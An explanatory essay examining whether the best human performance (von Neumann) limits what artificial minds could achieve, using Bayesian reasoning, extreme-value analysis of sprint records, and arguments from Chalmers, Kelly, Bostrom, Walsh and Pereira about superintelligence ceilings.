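# Whether the Range of Human Ability Bounds What Artificial Minds Could Do

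## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

The most capable people who have lived are the most capable general minds anyone has long experience with. Philosophers, AI researchers and their critics disagree about what the performance of those people implies about other minds, especially artificial ones. It may be close to a limit that holds for every mind, or it may only reflect how far one primate species happened to get, given the size of its skull and the speed of its nerve cells.

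In a typical exchange, one person says that no AI will ever be much cleverer than John von Neumann, and another answers that a faster von Neumann is easy to imagine. People in this debate often pick von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and design early computers, as the cleverest person on record. The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* gives the claim that a machine with only human data to learn from cannot outdo the smartest human, and in reply describes a million von Neumanns working together at machine speed.

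The two speakers may not disagree. Someone can imagine a fast von Neumann without knowing whether anyone could build one, whether speed counts as cleverness, or what he would get done with the extra time.

### Four things the claim can mean

The boldest reading of "human ability bounds AI" is that there is a hard ceiling, so that no possible mind does much better than the best people. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) challenges readers by asking, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He reasons that temperature, speed and the other physical quantities all have limits, so intelligence presumably has one too. That is plausible, but it does not establish where the limit lies. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, accepts that physics and computation limit intelligence but sees little reason to think that human thought comes close to those limits, since it would be a surprising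 coincidence if evolution had reached them just recently. Kelly's own view is weaker than a hard ceiling. He allows that machines already beat people at arithmetic and recall and will beat them at much else, but he denies that any single machine will do everything better than we do.

A plateau would be a limit of engineering. Better minds would be possible, but efforts to build them would stall near the human level. Chalmers describes two ways this could happen. Builders of human-level intelligence might lack the ability to make anything cleverer than themselves. Or they might succeed, but with diminishing returns, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that halve each generation never compound to more than about 21% in total.

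Chalmers's answer depends on whether AI will come from an "extendible" method, meaning one that its users can easily improve. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer, whereas biological reproduction is not obviously so. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, also judge a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. A large collective could outperform people even if each of its members had stalled at that level. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, goes further and calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

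Other people use the human range as a yardstick. They take the gap between an ordinary person and von Neumann to show how far apart levels of ability are, and so how much work separates one from the next. The premise that people differ rather little has led to opposite conclusions. According to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Einstein may seem vastly cleverer than a village idiot, but the gap between the village idiot and a mouse is far larger, so the human level is a "minor pit stop" that machines will soon pass. Yet a letter quoted in Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* expresses the worry that people who put everybody on roughly one level will find it easy to deny that anything could be far above it.

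The yardstick has another weakness. Very able and much less able people have brains of nearly the same design, but AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that this similarity does not show that little engineering separates them. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in ability, a less able brain is partly a good design with faults in it, and it is easier to put faults into a machine than to design it.

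Finally, the limited effect claim is that even if better minds are possible and engineers build them, they would achieve little more than people do. Kelly calls the contrary belief "thinkism". He argues that thinking alone cannot solve cancer or ageing, because cells metabolise at their own pace, experiments on living things take days or years, and reasoning cannot supply data that nobody has collected. Genewein and colleagues list much the same constraint among the limits on any superintelligence.

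The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a limited effect, but they argue from a distinction between intelligence and control over the environment. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay of the same name, they expect AI to have no meaningful superiority in geopolitical forecasting or mass persuasion. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI is not normal technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the opponent. By contrast, Bostrom (2009) writes in *Superintelligence* that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

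Artificial minds could have a large effect on the world even if there is a ceiling on how intelligent each one can be. A commenter in the online discussion *The limits of intelligence* remarked that even if von Neumann is the smartest thing that will ever exist, a few million of him would change civilisation.

### Range, ceiling and headroom

The human range on a task is the spread of performance from the least to the most capable people. The ceiling is the highest performance any possible mind could reach on that task, and the headroom is the distance from the best human performance to the ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because most adults can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon. Multiplying long numbers has very large headroom, because even a pocket calculator is much faster and more accurate than the best human.

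A ceiling can also apply only to one design of mind. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asks whether brains made of neurons are near a physical limit on how much information they can process. Such a limit would not apply to computers. For computers, the Foresight Institute article argues that any fixed amount of computation must have some ceiling on the intelligence it can produce. Suppose a person runs an AI program by hand, moving cards around a room, perhaps a quadrillion times more slowly than a computer would. If better programming could extract ever more intelligence from each step, the person could eventually run a mind in real time with the cards, which is clearly impossible. So intelligence per operation has a maximum. The argument does not show how far below that maximum human brains or present programs are.

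An existence proof is a single actual case showing that a level of ability is possible, and so that the ceiling is at least that high. Kelly mentions that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which shows that a kind of memory outside the human range is possible in a brain far smaller than ours. But an existence proof doesn't show whether higher levels are possible. Von Neumann's ability shows that a mind can reach his level, but the next level up might be impossible or might be easy.

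### Imagined enhancements and three forms of superintelligence

The fast von Neumann is an imagined enhancement, meaning a change to a human-like mind that someone has described but nobody has built. Three common examples are a larger brain, faster thought, and enhanced or combined talents. The argument for a larger brain starts from the fact that a human head has to fit through the birth canal, while a computer can fill a building. Enhanced or combined talents might mean one mind with the abilities of both the best mathematician and the best general, or a talent that no person has ever had.

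*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates how much faster than a human physics might allow a digital mind to think. It compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. If the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, then a billion operations a second can do the work of a million spikes, and the digital mind thinks 10,000 times faster. Some neurons fire several times faster than a hundred times a second, which would reduce the figure proportionately. The calculation does not estimate what simulating a whole neuron would take.

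Superintelligence usually means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do work that other animals cannot. According to Leo and Pablo's reference wiki entry *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires the collective form to vastly outstrip the overall performance of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so no existing company or university qualifies.

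The three forms are good at different things. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together finish only a little sooner than one. The differences may fade in the long run, since any of the three forms could work on building the other two.

Faster thought leads to speed superintelligence, and a million copies of von Neumann lead to collective superintelligence. A larger brain or a new mix of talents would, if it led to any superintelligence, lead to the quality form. The opening exchange goes wrong over the distinction between speed and quality. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, and someone who uses the word that way can accept the fast von Neumann and still claim that nobody will be much cleverer. Speed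 also cannot fully substitute for quality. As the Foresight Institute article notes, there are many tests that one person will pass and another never will, however much time he has.

### From Good to DeepMind

The modern discussion starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it would probably come before 2000, and that the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about the circuitry has held up well. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added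 that machines could design faster processors and then use them to think faster. Chalmers set out Good's argument as premises and a conclusion in 2010, and Bostrom's book followed. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is a critic of the idea, lists all four among its defenders, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Definitions have become more demanding over time, and a machine could meet Good's while falling well short of the one Genewein and colleagues use. Good's machine has to far surpass any one person. Chalmers's superintelligence has to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

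### Priors, likelihood ratios and standard deviations

A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before looking at the evidence in question. If it rains one night in five where you live, then before you open the curtains in the morning, your prior that it rained overnight is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. You look out and the street is wet. Say the street is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because a cleaning lorry sometimes comes by, after 10% of dry ones. The ratio is 9. The rule for combining the two is

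new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and 1 to 4 times 9 gives 9 to 4, or about 69%. If you had noticed only that your neighbour's car was in its usual place, which is as likely after a dry night as after a wet one, the ratio would be 1 and you would still be at 20%. The fact that nobody on record has far outdone von Neumann needs the same treatment: its weight depends on how probable it would be if the ceiling were very high.

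Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who reasons in this way. According to Gizmodo, he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Evidence also cannot change the view of someone who starts out certain that no mind can exceed ours, or certain that one can.

A standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread around an average. If the men in a town average 176 cm with an SD of 7 cm, a man of 197 cm is 3 SD above the average. If their heights follow the normal bell curve, only about 1 man in 740 is taller than that. Intelligence tests report scores in the same unit. It measures how rare a score is among people, not how much more a person 3 SD above average can do than a person 2 SD above. It also has no obvious meaning for a machine outside that population.

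### Which evidence bears on which claim

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it most | Evidence that helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Cases of performance far above the best humans; games in which programs come close to perfect play; limits from physics and computation | Studies of differences among people, which stop at the best person |
| Plateau | The record of AI systems, above all those that learned from human work | Limits from physics, since engineers could stall anywhere below them |
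| Yardstick | How widely people differ and why; comparisons of brains; tests that put people and machines on one scale | A single existence proof, which gives a point and no distance |
| Limited effect | What the most able people achieve beyond the merely able; what AI adds to science | Games, where better play changes little off the board |

Forecasts of AI progress are relevant mainly to the plateau. Many of them assume a width for the human range to predict a date, so those forecasts cannot also count as evidence for the yardstick.

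An AI system that outperforms the best humans at one task refutes the claim of a hard ceiling near human performance for that task only. This is compatible with Kelly's view that no single machine will be better at everything. It can also be hard to tell whether a result exceeds human ability. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent AI results, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used in much scientific computing. If such an algorithm is faster than any that people had found, it exceeds what people had done, but it takes a further argument to show that people could not have found it with more time.

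## What the best human performances show about a ceiling

Von Neumann's example shows that the ceiling on ability is at least as high as the level he reached, and that a human brain is enough to reach it. Applying this to machines takes an extra step. People also argue that, because he is the best case on record, little ability beyond his is possible, but this inference is much weaker than it looks.

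Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that a close enough simulation of those parts would reproduce its behaviour. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any ordinary computer could do what a human mind does. Chalmers replies that even Penrose considers the brain a physical mechanism, though one that relies on quantum processes no algorithm captures, and that nothing obvious stops engineers from building a machine that uses the same processes. If Chalmers is right, artificial minds can in principle reach von Neumann's level too. Copying brains would not by itself take them further, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

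### The best of eight billion

The argument for a low ceiling is that none of the billions of people who have lived was much cleverer than von Neumann, so probably nothing can be. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly that observation supports a low ceiling.

If an ability follows the bell curve and has its own unit, as height does, about one of the 8 billion people alive should be more than 6.3 SD above the average. The best person alive should therefore be near that level. For the roughly 100 billion people ever born, the figure rises only to about 6.7 SD, because the curve falls so steeply at that distance.

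Now suppose that the best person is at 6.3 SD, and compare a ceiling at or above 6.3 SD with no ceiling. If the ceiling exists, nobody can be above it. If there is no ceiling, the chance that nobody is above the ceiling's proposed height is about e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of people expected above that height under the curve. The likelihood ratio in favour of the ceiling is therefore about eⁿ.

| Ceiling | Expected number of people above it if there were no ceiling | Likelihood ratio, compared with no ceiling |
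|---|---|---|
| 6 SD | 8 | 0, since someone has already passed it |
| Just above 6.3 SD | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 6.5 SD | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 SD | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 20 SD | Practically none | 1 |
| 100 SD | Practically none | 1 |

Ceilings at 7, 20 and 100 standard deviations (SD) above the mean all predict the same best person almost equally well. Someone who initially gives a 10% chance to a ceiling at 7 SD and 90% to one at 100 SD should move only to 10.1% and 89.9% after seeing the best human performance. Even a ceiling exactly at the best person's level would see its odds rise by a factor of only about three. The record of human achievement therefore rules out ceilings below the best person's level but gives almost no evidence about which higher ceiling is right, so the probabilities of those ceilings depend almost entirely on the prior.

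This calculation assumes a bell curve, which nobody has checked that far out for any mental ability. If the real distribution had a fatter tail, very high scores would be less rare, and their absence would be stronger evidence of a ceiling. A curve that put ten people in every 8 billion above 7 SD would raise the ratio for a ceiling there from 1.01 to about 22,000. But relying on that figure would require knowing the shape of the tail without having observed anyone in it.

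### Looking for a crowd at the top

A ceiling on ability is visible only if it is low enough to affect many people. On an exam that is too easy, the best students all get 98, 99 or 100, even if a harder exam would have spread them far apart. A ceiling on ability should bunch the best people together in the same way. The bell curve puts about 2,300 of 8 billion people above 5 SD. If a limit at 5 SD held them all back, they would be almost tied for first place. With no limit in reach, the best person should be ahead of the second by about 0.15 SD on average, and the second ahead of the third by about half that.

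IQ scores cannot show this kind of crowding. To norm a test, its makers give it to a sample of people, rank the raw results, and assign scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who ranks in the top 1 in 740 gets about 145, however large or small the raw gap to the people just behind. If a ceiling had squeezed the top thousand people together, the norming would spread them out again. Data are also scarce at the top. In a sample of 2,000 people, the best result corresponds to an IQ of about 150, and any higher score is an extrapolation.

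Norming also hides changes in the whole population, because it keeps the average IQ at 100 by definition. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the rise in test performance over the last century, known as the Flynn effect, is visible only when the norming is removed. Chalmers puts the rise at three points a decade.

An IQ far above the human range means even less. In one online argument about AI, a participant supposed that human IQ could perhaps rise a thousandfold, or might level off at 210. About 1 person in 9 trillion would reach an IQ of 210, so the score describes rarity in a population a thousand times larger than the real one. A thousandfold increase from the average of 100 would give an IQ of 100,000, which has no meaning. To look for a ceiling, researchers need performances measured in units that don't depend on who else took part.

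### The fastest possible hundred metres

Sprinting has such a unit and thousands of recorded results. Statisticians analyse these results with extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its central quantity is the extreme-value index, which describes how quickly results become rarer towards the top. The bell curve has an index of zero and no upper limit. A negative index indicates a finite limit, and therefore the crowding that IQ scores don't show.

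Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used 25,244 race times from 5,618 men between 1991 and 2023, with up to five annual best times for each athlete. They converted the times into speeds and estimated an index of about −0.20. With that value, the number of runs faster than a given speed is proportional to the fifth power of the gap between that speed and the limit, so halving the gap leaves only one run in 32.

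Einmahl and He then estimated the limit from a graph, plotting each speed against its rank (first, second, third and so on) raised to the power 0.2. If the theory fits, the points lie near a straight line, and extending the line to rank zero gives the fastest possible speed. A line fitted to roughly the fastest 5% of times gave a limit of 37.72 km/h, or 9.54 seconds for the 100 metres. The median estimate across cut-offs from 3% to 7% was 9.56 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 2009 world record of 9.58. A more cautious calculation gave 9.49 seconds as a 95% lower bound on the limit. For women, the estimate was 10.34 seconds, compared with a record of 10.49 that has stood since 1988.

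An earlier estimate, announced in a Tilburg University press release, put the limit for men at 9.29 seconds. Einmahl and Jan Magnus had based it on the single best times of 970 athletes. The fastest of those times was 9.78, so there seemed to be room for about half a second of improvement. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, by Einmahl and Smeets, put the limit at 9.51 seconds, using data that ended in June 2008. Bolt ran 9.58 the following year, much faster than anyone before him but still slower than the estimated limit. The method did well on that test, but the move from 9.29 to 9.56 is many times larger than the 0.02 seconds of improvement now supposed to remain. Anyone who tried to estimate a ceiling on thinking this way would have far poorer data than sprint times.

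Einmahl and He also restrict their claim to "the present conditions". They ask how fast a human could run tomorrow, and leave open what new training methods, shoes or drugs might do later. Their estimate applies only to humans, not to everything that can run.

In August 2026 a robot passed their limit. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid robot built in Beijing, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games. It had run 8.86 the previous day, when, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), it hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell. Three days before that, the robot record had been 9.39 seconds, already faster than the cautious bound for men. The robots raced in their own category and under their own conditions, so Bolt keeps his record. But the limit that is so clear in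 25,000 human sprints applies to legs made of muscle and bone, not to a two-legged machine made of other materials.

Even if somebody found that the best human thinkers perform at nearly the same level, the cause would be unclear. The limit might come from the human design, as in sprinting, and not apply to machines, or it might come from the task, as in noughts and crosses, and apply to machines too. Human scores look much the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what perfect performance would be or testing a different design to find its limit.

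### How much of a coincidence would it be?

If the human record reveals so little about what lies above it, the argument has to rest on priors. Chalmers gives the usual argument for a high ceiling, which is that it would be an odd coincidence if humans were just below the limit. One of his critics, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, granted that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers replied that it would be just as surprising if the minimum were merely close to the maximum, because the space of possible computations is vast, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument.

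If our ancestors started building cities more or less as soon as they were clever enough to, then people today are not far above the minimum intelligence needed to do so. A ceiling just above human ability would then be just above that minimum too. This reasoning applies better to the average person than to von Neumann, and how much better depends on how wide the human range is.

How surprising would the coincidence be in numbers? Suppose that the ceiling is somewhere between 1 and C times the ability of the best human. It cannot be below 1, because of the existence proof. Suppose also that every doubling is equally likely to contain it, so that a ceiling between 1 and 2 times human has the same chance as one between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. Statisticians call this a prior that is uniform in the logarithm, and people often choose it when they have no idea of the scale of a quantity. The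 chance that the ceiling is less than twice the best human is then

ln 2 / ln C

and everything depends on C.

| C, the highest ceiling considered | Chance that the ceiling is within 10% of the best human | Chance that it is less than twice the best human | Ceiling with even odds of being higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 30% | 3.2 times the best human |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 10% | 32 times |
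| 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 5% | 1,000 times |

A ceiling just above us would be a coincidence if C is a million, but unremarkable if C is 10, about as unlikely as two coins both coming up heads. So the coincidence argument works only for someone who already has reason to think that enormously higher ability might be possible. Using it to persuade someone who doubts this is somewhat circular, because they will choose a small C and not be surprised by a ceiling just above us.

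C might come from outside the argument, such as from the physics of computers, but a million times as much computation need not make a mind a million times as able. If each doubling of computation added only a fixed amount of ability, a million-fold increase would add that amount only about twenty times, and a C taken directly from the hardware would be far too high.

The calculation also needs a ratio scale, one on which "twice as much" means something. Speed in kilometres per hour is such a scale, but IQ is not, and it is doubtful whether general intelligence has one at all. Even where an ability can be counted, there may be several ways to count it. For example, the number of *pairs* of items a mind can compare grows roughly as the square of the number of items it can hold in attention at once, so doubling the pairs takes only about 1.4 times as many items. With C at 10 for items, the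 chance of a ceiling below twice human is 30% if we count items but only 15% if we count pairs, even though the mind and the ceiling are the same. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive sense of how far apart minds are.

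Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agrees that there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to the limit, but he sees equally little reason to think that the limit must be far beyond us. Physics sets some limits, such as the speed of light, and Walsh expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than the biological limits on brains. Other limits may emerge from complexity itself. His example is Dunbar's number. The size of primates' brains is correlated with the size of their social groups, which suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit that nobody could have predicted from physics.

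Dunbar's number is a weak precedent because it comes from comparing primate brains and, like the sprint estimates, describes the limit of one family of designs. The limit Walsh has in mind would still allow machines to surpass people. He predicted in the same paper that AI would reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow.

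Another of Walsh's arguments supports Chalmers here. Walsh objects to the idea that human intelligence is a tipping point, after which progress suddenly speeds up, because science keeps finding that humans are less special than they thought, such as that the universe does not revolve around the Earth and that we differ little from other apes. If human intelligence is not special, it is also an unlikely place for a universal limit. This doesn't show how far away the limit is, since a ceiling at three times the level of the best human would not make us special either.

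Chalmers and Walsh are thus closer than they appear, since both think it unlikely that the ceiling is very close to human ability. But Chalmers has a large C in mind, and Walsh does not see what would justify one. Chalmers also argues in his reply that even if human thinking already uses close to the best possible algorithms, speed and numbers could still produce something far beyond us, such as a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project achieved in years. That argument relies on an imagined enhancement rather than on the record of human performance.

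### Did evolution stop because it had reached the limit?

Chalmers's surprise depends on treating the human level and the ceiling as unrelated. They would be related if evolution had pushed intelligence upwards and stopped only because it reached the ceiling. In that case, it would not be a coincidence that humans are near it.

One contributor to an online debate about AI argued that because intelligence consistently helped our ancestors reproduce, selection should already have carried us most of the way to whatever limit exists. The contributor was 60% confident that superhuman intelligence is impossible and guessed, with some embarrassment about the figures, that the limit lies 8 to 12 standard deviations above the human average.

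A limit at 8 SD would be less than 2 SD above the best of 8 billion people. No survey of human beings could confirm or refute it, because on the bell curve only about 1 person in 1.6 quadrillion lies above 8 SD. The world's population would have to be 200,000 times larger for us to expect even one such person. The case for a limit at 8 to 12 SD rests entirely on the argument about evolution.

In the same debate, one reply to that argument was that selection is slow when a generation takes 15 to 25 years, and that it more or less ended once most people survived long enough to have children. Another participant disputed that it had ended so early. In pre-industrial Britain, wealth and success at work were strongly correlated with the number of surviving children, so selection for abilities that earned money probably continued until quite recently. But if selection was still at work a few centuries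 ago, that suggests human ability was still rising rather than already at its limit.

Others asked why intelligence should differ from the many evolved abilities that technology has far surpassed, such as flying speed. Selection has favored birds that fly well for more than a hundred million years, yet a passenger jet is much faster than any of them in level flight. Given enough time, selection approaches the best that can be done with living tissue, a limited food supply and a body that has to grow from a single cell.

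Evolution can also get stuck well below even that. It moves in small steps, each of which has to be useful in itself, so it may stop at a local peak, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. The contributor acknowledged this possibility but knew of no evidence that it had happened to human intelligence. Chalmers plays down the same worry for AI, arguing that intelligence can vary in so many ways that there is usually some path upwards. He adds that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a promising but distant design.

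The contributor eventually conceded that the evolutionary argument was weaker than it had first seemed, and offered another. History records nobody whose plots were so clever that every possible outcome served the plotter. The contributor took this to rule out a limit between 20 and 50 standard deviations (SD), leaving one either beyond 50 SD or at 8 to 12. But if ability follows the bell curve, no human at 20 SD would ever have been born, whether or not such a mind is possible. The absence of such plotters from history is therefore equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

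The contributor chose between the two remaining options by pointing out that people can already prove results about the difficulty of computation that would also apply to far cleverer minds, and took this as a sign that we are near the top. This is weak evidence, because someone can understand a limit without being close to it, as a schoolchild does when learning that nothing travels faster than light.

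### An argument from finding oneself human

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that you are a person, whereas the arguments so far start from how well people perform. Anthropic arguments draw conclusions from one's own position among all observers. If 95% of people have one variant of a gene, 5% have the other, and you don't know which you have, you should be 95% confident that you have the common one. Conversely, if you know your own variant but not the percentages, you should think that yours is probably the common one.

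Pereira applies this to minds across the whole of time. Suppose that superintelligences will one day exist in large numbers, with far richer experience than ours. Nearly all the experience there ever is would then belong to them, and it would be strange to find yourself a mere human. Since you *are* a human, such a future is less likely than you would otherwise have thought. The argument has three premises:

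1. If anyone creates one superintelligence, many will follow. Pereira uses Chalmers's definition of superintelligence.
2. If there are many, they will dominate the total amount of conscious experience.
3. They probably do not dominate it, because we should expect to be typical.

Pereira concludes that we will probably not create one.

To illustrate how strong the effect could be, suppose that superintelligences, if anyone ever builds them, will have 99.9% of all experience. A randomly chosen piece of experience would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of not belonging to a superintelligence, compared with a 100% chance if nobody ever builds them. Finding that it doesn't belong to one therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 against superintelligences ever existing. Someone who began at even odds would end up with a probability of about 0.1% that they ever will. By comparison, the observation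 that nobody lies above 7 SD had a likelihood ratio of 1.01.

Pereira defends the seemingly absurd idea that minds which do not exist yet could affect what we should believe now, using an example from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. You have an emerald but do not know which century you are in. The sensible bet is the later century, because if everyone with an emerald bets that way, five thousand people win and three lose. This is true even though, if you were one of the three, the five thousand would not have been born yet.

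The contested assumption is about what to count. If each observer counts once, humans are already very untypical, because other animals vastly outnumber us and many of them are probably conscious. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by how much consciousness it contains, on the view that a human mind has more of it than a mouse's. This weighting might make humans typical again. But nobody has a workable measure of amounts of consciousness, and Pereira accepts that it is an open question whether human minds outweigh those of all other animals combined. If they do not, we are already untypical, and being untypical in a future full of superintelligences would be no special reason to doubt that future.

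The second premise fails if superintelligent machines are not conscious. The philosopher John Searle held that a digital computer only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. On his view, humans would remain as typical as before, however many such machines existed. Pereira replies that single neurons understand nothing either, and that engineers could copy the biological method anyway. The first premise fails if the future contains only a few superintelligences, or if most computing power goes into simulating minds like ours. Pereira doubts that simulations would make minds like ours typical again, because a simulation can never do more computing than the machine that runs it.

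More fundamentally, the result depends on which rule of anthropic reasoning one adopts. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this rule, though he discusses it in connection with how easily intelligence evolves. On Pereira's own weighting, a future full of superintelligences contains 1,000 times as much experience as one without them, so the rule raises its relative odds by a factor of 1,000. The fact that you turned out to be human then lowers those odds by the same factor. The two factors cancel exactly, so being human gives you no evidence about superintelligence. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule is right, so a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is only as reliable as the choice of rule behind it.

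Even if we grant all its premises, the argument is about which minds will exist, not which could exist. Pereira says openly that it identifies no particular obstacle, since superintelligence might be much harder to build than people imagine, or we might destroy ourselves first. The argument is consistent with a universe where every civilisation destroys itself just before building a superintelligence, however high the ceiling is.

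## Reasoning from minds that have only been imagined

Nobody can read the height of the ceiling off the record of human achievement, so many people argue instead from minds that don't exist yet. A commenter in one online discussion of AI thought it overwhelmingly likely that superhuman intelligence is possible, because it is so easy to imagine a person who thinks faster and has more working memory, the information someone can hold in mind and use at once. The same commenter added that, strictly speaking, we don't know it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

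1. Start with the best human, say von Neumann. His mind was possible, because it existed.
2. Imagine changes to it, such as more working memory, faster thought, a larger brain, or several people's talents in one mind.
3. Judge how likely it is that each change is feasible and that it would help.
4. Conclude that at least one of the changes almost certainly works, so a mind better than von Neumann's is possible.

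Step 3 combines two judgements. If faster thought is 75% likely to be feasible and, if feasible, 80% likely to help, then it has a 60% chance of working. Step 4 is arithmetic. If the enhancements succeed or fail independently, and each has its own probability p of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − Π(1 − p)

where Π is an instruction to multiply together the chances that each one fails. Suppose a larger brain has a 0.5 chance of working, faster thought 0.6 and combined talents 0.4. These numbers are only for illustration. All three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, so at least one works with probability 0.88.

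### One obstacle for all of them

The enhancements may not be independent. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a single obstacle defeats all three, perhaps because human thought is already near the upper limit, or because problems get harder so steeply that extra brain and extra time hardly help. If the overall chances stay at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, all the successes have to fall within the 0.7 of probability where the obstacle doesn't exist. Without the obstacle, the chances are therefore 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for a larger brain, 0.86 for faster thought and 0.57 for combined talents. If the enhancements are otherwise independent, all three then fail only 1.7% of the time, and the overall chance that at least one works is 0.7 × 0.983, or about 0.69.

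Each enhancement is as likely to work as before, but the chance that at least one works has dropped from 0.88 to 0.69 because the failures now tend to come together. If a larger brain turns out not to help, that is evidence that the obstacle exists, so the other two enhancements are less likely to work. Someone who originally chose 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 without considering a shared obstacle should go lower still, to 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.62.

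A longer list cannot solve this problem, as the following table shows for enhancements that each have a 0.5 chance overall.

| Number of enhancements | Chance that at least one works, if independent | Chance that at least one works, with a 0.3 chance of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.70 |

So "almost certainly" in step 4 depends mostly on how confident someone is that nothing blocks all the enhancements at once. If we don't know how the enhancements are related, we can only say that their combined probability of success is at least that of the most promising one, which was 0.6 in the first example.

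The conclusion also leaves open how much better the new mind would be. A larger brain might have a 0.5 chance of helping a little but only a 0.1 chance of producing a mind as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond the rest of us. Three enhancements with a 0.1 chance each, even if they are independent, give only a 0.27 chance that at least one produces such a mind. It is a mistake to defend the argument using the probabilities of small improvements and then draw conclusions about superintelligence, which is less likely.

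### Conceivable but impossible

One objection is that imagining something doesn't make it possible. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) sets out. Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, and practically possible if someone could do it in the actual circumstances. Most philosophers place metaphysical possibility between the logical and the physical. It covers every way the world could really have been, including with different laws of nature. A mind whose parts exchange signals faster than light may be metaphysically possible, but nobody could build one.

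Stephen Yablo argues that conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible, roughly as seeing something is evidence that it is there. The evidence can mislead, but it counts until there is a reason to doubt it. In his work on consciousness, Chalmers makes the stronger claim that ideal conceivability guarantees possibility. A situation is ideally conceivable if a reasoner free of all cognitive limitations could form a coherent and sufficiently detailed conception of it that further reasoning would not undermine. Picturing von Neumann with a bigger head falls short of this standard, because it shows only that the person noticed no contradiction, and ignorance makes contradictions easy to miss. A person who has never learned what water consists of will see no contradiction in water without hydrogen. Chalmers's principle also guarantees only metaphysical possibility, while an engineer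 needs physical and practical possibility.

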